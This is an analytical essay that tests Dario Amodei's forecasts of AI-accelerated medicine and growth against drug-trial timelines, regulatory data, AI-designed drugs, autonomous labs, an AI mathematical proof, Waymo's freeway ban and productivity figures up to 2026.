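Amodei is right that more effective drugs can be tested in smaller trials. Suppose half of patients recover without treatment. To show reliably that a drug raises this to 55%, a trial needs about 1,560 people in each group. If the drug raises it to 90%, about 20 in each group are enough. To show that approval can be fast, Amodei cites the mRNA vaccines against COVID, which regulators approved in nine months and, he says, arguably should have approved in two. He expects good drugs to take about a year from start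 to finish.

The COVID vaccines were exceptionally quick to develop. *Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases*, a study of ten years of European approvals, reports that the fastest took eight months of clinical development, compared with a median of 7.3 years for all the infectious-disease medicines it covers. The vaccines' effectiveness was only one reason for this speed. In a pandemic, unvaccinated volunteers catch the disease within weeks, so a trial can soon show whether a vaccine works. Governments had also bought doses in advance, and regulators treated the work as an emergency.

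Ordinary drugs give a better idea of how much time a good result saves. *Use of Expedited Regulatory Programs and Clinical Development Times* covers 340 treatments that the FDA approved between 2015 and 2022. Those with no special programme spent a median of 7.2 years in clinical development. The median was 5.2 years for drugs with "breakthrough" status, which the FDA gives when early results look much better than existing treatment, and 4.9 years for those with accelerated approval. The lung cancer drug adagrasib, one of the quickest on record outside the pandemic, took 2.9 years according to *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs*. Promising drugs do go faster, but they have still taken much longer than a year. Amodei can fairly reply that few of them were as good as the ones he has in mind.

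The research company IQVIA (2026) puts the median for the whole process at 10 years in 2025. It isn't falling steadily either, since the trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials (2026) gives 9.7 years for 2023 and 8.9 for 2024. These figures determine how many times scientists could develop a drug, learn from the result and try again:

| Time to develop one drug | Complete rounds in 5 years | Complete rounds in 10 years |
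|---|---|---|
| 1 year (Amodei's estimate) | 5 | 10 |
| 2.9 years (adagrasib) | 1 | 3 |
| 4.9 years (median with accelerated approval) | 1 | 2 |
| 10 years (median in 2025) | 0 | 1 |

The middle rows are slightly optimistic because they leave out the regulator's review, but scientists needn't wait for approval before starting again. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* splits a typical 10.5 years into 2.3 for the first phase of trials, 3.6 for the second, 3.3 for the third and 1.3 for review. If a team learned enough from the first phase to begin an improved drug at once, that drug would still arrive 12.8 years after the original drug's trials began.

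Amodei says a few tries would be enough. If each try took a year, they would fit easily into his timeline. But at today's pace, the AI would have to get most drugs right the first time. Amodei himself thinks that is unlikely, as he explains when he rejects the idea of a hundred years of progress in one year.

Running many trials at once produces more drugs that work, but it doesn't produce any of them sooner. This approach works well when scientists have many independent ideas for treating a disease, but less well for Alzheimer's if they learn from each failed trial what they should have tried instead.

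Ruxandra Teslo, who has a doctorate in genomics and campaigns for faster trials, disputes the one-year figure in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026). She says the figure comes from confusing a trial's chance of success with its speed. Her example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. Experiments on rats predict so well which drugs will work that 83.7% of final-phase trials succeed, against an average of 57.8%. Yet only two drugs remain in late-stage development. To prove that a drug prevents fractures, a company has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion.

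A reader who replied to Teslo on Asimov Press imagined a drug that makes every patient perfectly healthy within months, and argued that nobody would insist on fifteen years of studies. Teslo's own example shows that the reader has a point. Suppose 2% of patients break a bone each year and a new drug prevents every fracture. In a one-year trial with 1,000 people in each group, there would be about 20 fractures without the drug and none with it, which is a convincing difference. But the trial would miss a side effect that appears after three years, and a trial of a drug that prevents Alzheimer's in healthy people would not give a quick result. Amodei acknowledges an extreme case of this delay, saying that if AI doubled the human lifespan within ten years, people might not know it yet.

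A better drug also does not shorten every delay. IQVIA (2025) found that the gaps between trials typically add 17 months to a drug's development. AI could cut some of that time by preparing documents and finding patients. Teslo thinks deeper reform is necessary, and points to Australia, where most early trials can start once an ethics committee approves them. People in the industry told her this is about twice as fast as in the United States. She adds that AI needs data from human trials to design better drugs, so slow trials also delay discovery.

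### From medicine to politics

Amodei becomes less confident as he moves away from biology. He is "not as confident" that AI can end poverty as he is that it can invent technology, because economies involve more human constraints and complexity. He mentions corruption, weak institutions and people who distrust effective treatments. He also doubts that an AI could plan a whole economy. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson told him that this doubt may be too cautious, since companies such as Walmart and Uber are starting to understand consumers better than any decentralised process could.

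Amodei is most hopeful about spreading medicine, since health campaigns have already eradicated smallpox. He guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries in five to ten years. For growth he offers only a "dream scenario" of 20% a year in the developing world, half from better economic decisions and half from new technology. He says this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per head in five to ten years. But starting from his figure of $2,000 a head, 20% growth gives about $12,400 even after the full ten years, slightly below China's $13,000 or so. If the population also grows by 2.5% a year, income per head would reach only about $9,700.

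The prediction of better decisions is the weaker half of this scenario. Amodei points out that East Asian planners achieved growth of about 10% through a few key policies, such as promoting exports. Other governments could read about those policies for decades, but many didn't adopt them or couldn't make them work. Amodei acknowledges the difficulty and asks how to persuade governments to listen to an AI finance minister while respecting their right to decide.

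Amodei sees "no strong reason" to expect AI by its nature to advance peace and democracy. AI can advise both sides of a conflict. It may even favour dictators, because it makes propaganda and surveillance more effective. This puts him closer to Jacobs than to Andreessen, who expected better-advised commanders to reduce deaths in war.

Amodei proposes a political answer in which democracies secure the supply of chips, gain a military lead, and share AI's benefits with countries that join them. He also imagines an AI that could teach dissidents how to undermine a dictator, provided the dictator could not block it. He admits that some of his hopes for government may be "unrealistically utopian".

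### What he has said since

In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay about the dangers of AI. It repeats his main forecast that we will likely get a century of scientific and economic progress in a decade. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, judged the essay entirely consistent with what Amodei had said before, which is true of biology but not quite of growth. Amodei now writes that his earlier essay suggested sustained growth of 10–20% a year might be possible, without mentioning that he had described this as a dream for poor countries. He also gives more weight to AI that improves AI, which he says is already speeding up Anthropic's work. He allows in a footnote that many effects on society may come a few years after the technology.

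He explained that delay in a February interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He expected change to be "extremely fast, but not instant". COVID vaccines took a year and a half to reach everyone, he said, and polio survives in remote places decades after scientists made a vaccine. Like Cowen, he worried that AI would discover drugs faster than the approval system could handle them.

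Patel thought Amodei was being too cautious. He argued that an AI can read a company's files in minutes, so it should be easier to take on than a new employee, and that if drug companies didn't want AIs, the AIs could start their own drug companies. Amodei replied that large firms still have to deal with legal checks, security and old software. He has a financial stake in how fast AI spreads. He told Patel that if Anthropic bought computing power on the assumption that its revenue would keep growing tenfold a year, and the growth came a year late, the company would go bankrupt.

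Amodei was 90% confident of getting the country of geniuses within ten years. Much of his remaining doubt concerned work that is hard to check, and one of his examples was a fundamental discovery like CRISPR. That doubt matters for his biology forecast because he expects such discoveries to drive the century of progress.

His public claims became bolder later in the year. Mion's *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (2026) reports that in September he predicted AI could help cure most diseases in five to ten years. Sina's *Anthropic CEO：AI有望在未来10年内“治愈大多数疾病”* (2026) includes his condition that people apply AI at every stage of biomedical research and development. In November, according to Constantin's *Can AI cure cancer?* (2026), he said in a video for prospective buyers of Anthropic's shares that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would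 be "relics of the past", and that he thought this would take less than a decade.

Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called this impossible for cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness. Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, dismissed such forecasts by technology leaders as "complete BS", Shrivastav reports in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?* Leiden said his company had assessed about 50 AI firms and none had produced a viable drug on its own. That is a reason to distrust sales pitches, but it is weak evidence of what an AI as capable as the one Amodei describes could do.

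Amodei's own 2024 essay better shows what is wrong with the November claim. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) points out that he made the timetable conditional on powerful AI and set different goals for each disease. If powerful AI arrives in 2027, his five to ten years would end between 2032 and 2037, so "less than a decade" fits all but the slowest case. If it arrives in 2030, most of that range would be too late. Even if the timetable held, he expected some rare cancers to persist, existing damage from Alzheimer's to be very hard to reverse, and the poorest countries to miss about half the benefits. In the same essay, he explained that Anthropic said little about AI's benefits partly because companies that talk about them can sound like propagandists.

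## What the record to 2026 shows

Amodei wanted people to ask how much extra intelligence helps in each field. By the end of 2026, there is enough evidence to start answering that question for some fields, which differ widely in how much they depend on experiments and permission.

### A century of work in four days

Mathematics comes closest to a pure test of intelligence, because a mathematician needs no laboratory or licence. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) notes that for roughly 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, which happens when the equations start to give infinite speeds. In September 2026 the company proved that it can. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents, running on an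 unreleased OpenAI model, found the proof under the direction of the company's mathematicians.

Cole (2026) reports in *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof* that the agents worked for 88 hours, then spent 17 more on a version that a computer can check line by line. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, they worked 880,000 hours in total, or about a hundred years of continuous work.

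There is a dispute over how much of the idea came from the agents. Live Science reported in September that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accuses OpenAI of adopting the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. OpenAI's proof requires an outside force to push the fluid. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge proved, with a great deal of help from AI, that the speeds can become infinite without such a force.

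These results are hard to explain if extra intelligence adds little everywhere, but they fit the bottleneck objection, since a mathematical project is nearly all thinking and almost nothing else can hold it back. Cowen had made an exception for specialised calculations that a machine can do alone. The agents needed only one physical input, computing power, which Andreessen also treats as scarce. Other mathematicians will take far longer than 88 hours to absorb the proof, but they can now rely on it before they finish reading it. Engineers gain less, since they already solve these equations approximately by computer, and the proof doesn't by itself improve their simulations.

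### Laboratories run by AI

Research in biology and chemistry takes hands-on laboratory work as well as intelligence. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, call both central bottlenecks in research, and they tried to relieve them together. They connected GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, to a robotic laboratory belonging to the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, to find a cheaper way of making proteins in a mixture of ingredients taken from broken-open bacteria. GPT-5 chose the mixtures, the robots prepared and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to plan the next round.

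The robots tested 29,527 mixtures in six rounds over six months. The best mixture produced a test protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 for the best published recipe.

People deserve part of the credit. Before the fourth round, the researchers improved the DNA and the bacterial extract, and gave GPT-5 internet access and the paper that described the published recipe. Results improved sharply in that round, but because the changes were made together, nobody can tell how much each contributed. Before it had the paper, though, GPT-5 had already suggested several of the ingredients that made the published recipe cheap.

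The reactions took little of the six months. Each mixture had to incubate for about 20 hours, so six rounds needed only five days of incubation if the robots ran each round's plates side by side. The team also had to replace solutions that the robots could not dispense accurately, buy new ingredients and share the equipment with other users. Most of the enzymes GPT-5 asked for were not for sale. A laboratory with more machines and a better stockroom could shrink most of these bottlenecks, which supports Amodei's view that many limits loosen with time. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports that the record took only three rounds and two months once GPT-5 had the paper and the extra tools. It also cautions that the team tested a single protein and still needed experienced operators.

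AI can also save time by choosing experiments so that fewer are needed. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes an AI system that sets up and supervises automated experiments. In five days and 23 experiments, it raised the yield of a chemical process from 30% to 59%. The campaign cost less than one directed by people, even including the AI, and used much less starting material. In another test, the system detected and corrected a faulty measurement halfway through, although it finished just short of its target. Rodriques' laboratory needed six months to trace its trouble to a rubber gasket, so an AI that catches such faults early could save a lot of time. However, a bad reading is easier to catch than a leaking gasket because the evidence is already in the data.

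The review *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) concludes that experiments of this kind do not show AI working unattended as a general scientist. It cites a 2025 study in which models that answered questions well were not reliably good at laboratory work. The successes so far have come where the robots already had the right instruments and the goal was a number they could measure within a day or so, neither of which is true of a drug trial.

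### Eighteen months to find a drug

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis scars the lungs until the patient can no longer breathe properly. Existing drugs slow the damage but do not reverse it. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to identify a protein, TNIK, as a promising target, and then to design rentosertib, a molecule that blocks it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* puts the time from finding the target to choosing the drug at roughly 18 months. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* puts the usual time at three to five years.

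Testing the drug has taken much longer:

| Stage of rentosertib's development | Time |
|---|---|
| From target to chosen drug | about 18 months |
| First trial in patients, June 2023 to August 2024 | 14 months |
| From the end of that trial to the first patient in the final-phase trial | 25 months |
| Treatment of each patient in the final-phase trial | 12 months |

*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the drug's first trial in patients. Researchers gave 71 people in China one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks, mainly to test whether the drug was safe. Depending on the dose, 72% to 83% of patients on the drug had some medical problem during the trial, compared with 71% on the placebo. Few had serious problems that the doctors blamed on the treatment.

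The exciting result was that the 18 patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 ml more air than before, while the 17 on the placebo could breathe out 20 ml less. A difference of nearly 120 ml would matter to patients, but the groups were very small. A rough calculation from the published margins of error gives a range of −11 to 248 ml for the true difference, so chance could explain it. The researchers also tried three doses, and the best result of three often overstates the real effect.

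A larger trial can settle the question. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that it had treated the first patient in the final phase. Drug Target Review reports that the company plans to enrol 320 patients across China and treat them for 52 weeks. It previously took nine months to enrol 71 patients. Even if it enrols all 320 in the same time, the last patient will not finish until the middle of 2028.

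Boehringer Ingelheim tested a rival drug, nerandomilast, on 1,177 patients with the same disease, also over 52 weeks, and found that it reduced the loss of lung capacity by 69 ml (AJMC, 2025). If Insilico's drug has a bigger effect, the company can test it on fewer patients, as Amodei argued, which might save some time. But those patients will still take the drug for a year, because doctors need to know whether the benefit lasts.

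Zasocitinib, a drug for the skin disease psoriasis, also has some claim to AI design and is further along. *Dermatology Times* calls its design AI-driven, but the label is debatable. Extrapolations' *Selective TYK2 Inhibition*, an account from the software company Schrödinger, credits physics-based computer models of how molecules bind. Schrödinger and its partner Nimbus chose the target protein in 2011. They had already designed one drug when a competitor's paper confirmed that a different part of the protein was a better target, so they started again. Using the software, they then found promising new molecules in about three months. They assessed more than 13,000 compounds by computer, which would have taken over five years in a laboratory.

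pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports that the drug completely cleared the skin of 35% of patients after 16 weeks, compared with 14% for the competitor's drug. Takeda, which now owns the drug, has results from nearly 3,000 patients and expects the FDA's decision in March 2027, about sixteen years after researchers chose the target. Today's software could probably shorten the early part of that process, but not the trials in nearly 3,000 people.

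These two drugs are also among the successes. IntuitionLabs lists several failures, including a BenevolentAI drug that missed its goals in 2023 and a cancer drug that Schrödinger stopped developing in 2025 after the treatment killed two patients. In *AI Meets IPF*, Insilico's own researchers say their faster discovery is worth nothing unless the drugs succeed in trials.

Faster discovery is still worthwhile. If AI cuts discovery from three to five years to a year and a half, and trials and review still take the typical 10.5 years, patients get the drug 11% to 23% sooner. This supports Cowen's view of the pace so far. It is a weaker test of Amodei's forecast, because he assumes AI far more capable than the systems used to discover these drugs.

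### What a faster regulator could save

The FDA has partly adopted Andreessen's proposal that regulators should use AI themselves. In June 2025 it gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa, which can summarise reports and compare documents. That month it also announced a voucher scheme that promises a decision in one or two months, instead of the usual ten to twelve, for drugs it considers national priorities. The scheme relies mainly on senior reviewers considering an application together, so any time it saves comes largely from a choice about priorities.

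Neither change can save more time than review takes now. Review accounts for 1.3 years of the typical 10.5-year timeline, so cutting it to two months would shorten the timeline by about 11%. If discovery also fell from four years to a year and a half, the total including discovery would fall by a quarter, from 14.5 years to 10.9, of which trials would take about nine. For zasocitinib, the FDA has allowed about six months for review, so an instant decision would bring the drug to patients half a year sooner, after a wait of more than fifteen years.

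Trials can go faster in some countries than in others, and rentosertib allows a rare comparison. Insilico first tested the drug in healthy volunteers in Australia, New Zealand and China, then began two similar trials in patients, one in China and one in the United States. The Chinese trial used 22 sites, enrolled all its patients in nine months and finished in August 2024. The American trial was still enrolling patients when the Chinese results came out in 2025.

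The drug and the intelligence behind it were the same in both countries, so something else caused the difference. Regulation may be part of it, as Andreessen and Teslo would expect. American patients may also have had more rival trials to choose from, or fewer American hospitals may have taken part. A country can lose a year or more finding patients, and much of that delay is avoidable, unlike the year of treatment that follows. AI could help by searching medical records for people who qualify, if hospitals allow it.

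### Driverless cars and the freeway ban

Dourado expected rules to limit how much AI would change some sectors, including transport. Waymo, the driverless taxi company that shares an owner with Google, has got further than his essay suggested. *Fortune* reported in November 2026 that its cars give more than half a million rides a week. By Waymo's own analysis, its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury over more than 270 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had in comparable conditions.

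On 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Several had driven into a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get round highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says its cars hit nothing and nobody was hurt. It then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept operating on city streets. By the end of the month, according to the motoring site Carscoops, it had issued two safety recalls, one without a fix.

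Andreessen could point out that the ban may send some passengers back to human drivers, who crash more often. That is a fair criticism if the safety record on freeways is as good as the record overall. But construction crews are exposed to a particular kind of mistake. To judge that risk, it is more useful to know that an ordinary driver would never try to slip past a police roadblock than to know how often ordinary drivers crash. The state also restricted only the roads where the failures had happened.

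The failures were partly failures of intelligence, since a car that correctly interpreted a line of patrol cars would have stopped. In this case, a more capable AI would help to remove the legal obstacle, which is a response to the AI's mistakes. This fits Amodei's account better than Dourado's.

Even a perfect car would need time to show that it was safe. American drivers are involved in roughly one death for every 80 million miles, so at the average rate there would be only three or four deaths in 270 million miles. That distance provides a good deal of evidence about injuries but very little about fatal crashes. Waymo can accumulate miles faster by putting more cars on the road, whereas adding patients would not shorten a five-year drug trial.

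### Growth and productivity

If AI were already removing the main limits on the economy, the effect should appear in national output. Axios reported in November that American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, well above the roughly 2.5% implied by Cowen's guess of an extra half a percentage point. But that figure covers only three months, and one of the main causes was companies' spending on AI. Building a data centre adds to output straight away, whether or not anyone later makes good use of the computers inside. Because much of the growth came from this spending, Andreessen's supporters cannot treat it as an economic return on AI.

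Output per hour of work is a better measure, and its growth looks much more ordinary. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that it rose by 2.1% over the year to the third quarter, at the low end of its range for the past two years. Whether that includes the half a point Cowen predicted depends on the baseline. Between the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic, output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year, and 2.1% exceeds that by slightly more than half a point. But the average since the 1940s is also about 2.1%, and by that comparison AI has added nothing.

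Slow adoption also means the figure could understate AI's eventual effect, because a company may get less done while it retrains its staff and rewrites its procedures. A modest figure in 2026 is therefore consistent with AI mattering little, or with it mattering a great deal once firms have reorganised around it.

The figures show that explosive growth has not begun, though nobody discussed here forecast that it would have by now. Growth of 20% or 30% a year would be obvious within a few quarters, but a gain as small as Cowen's half a point is very hard to detect. If productivity growth in a typical year is about one and a half percentage points above or below its long-run average, it would take about 35 years of figures to distinguish that gain from chance.
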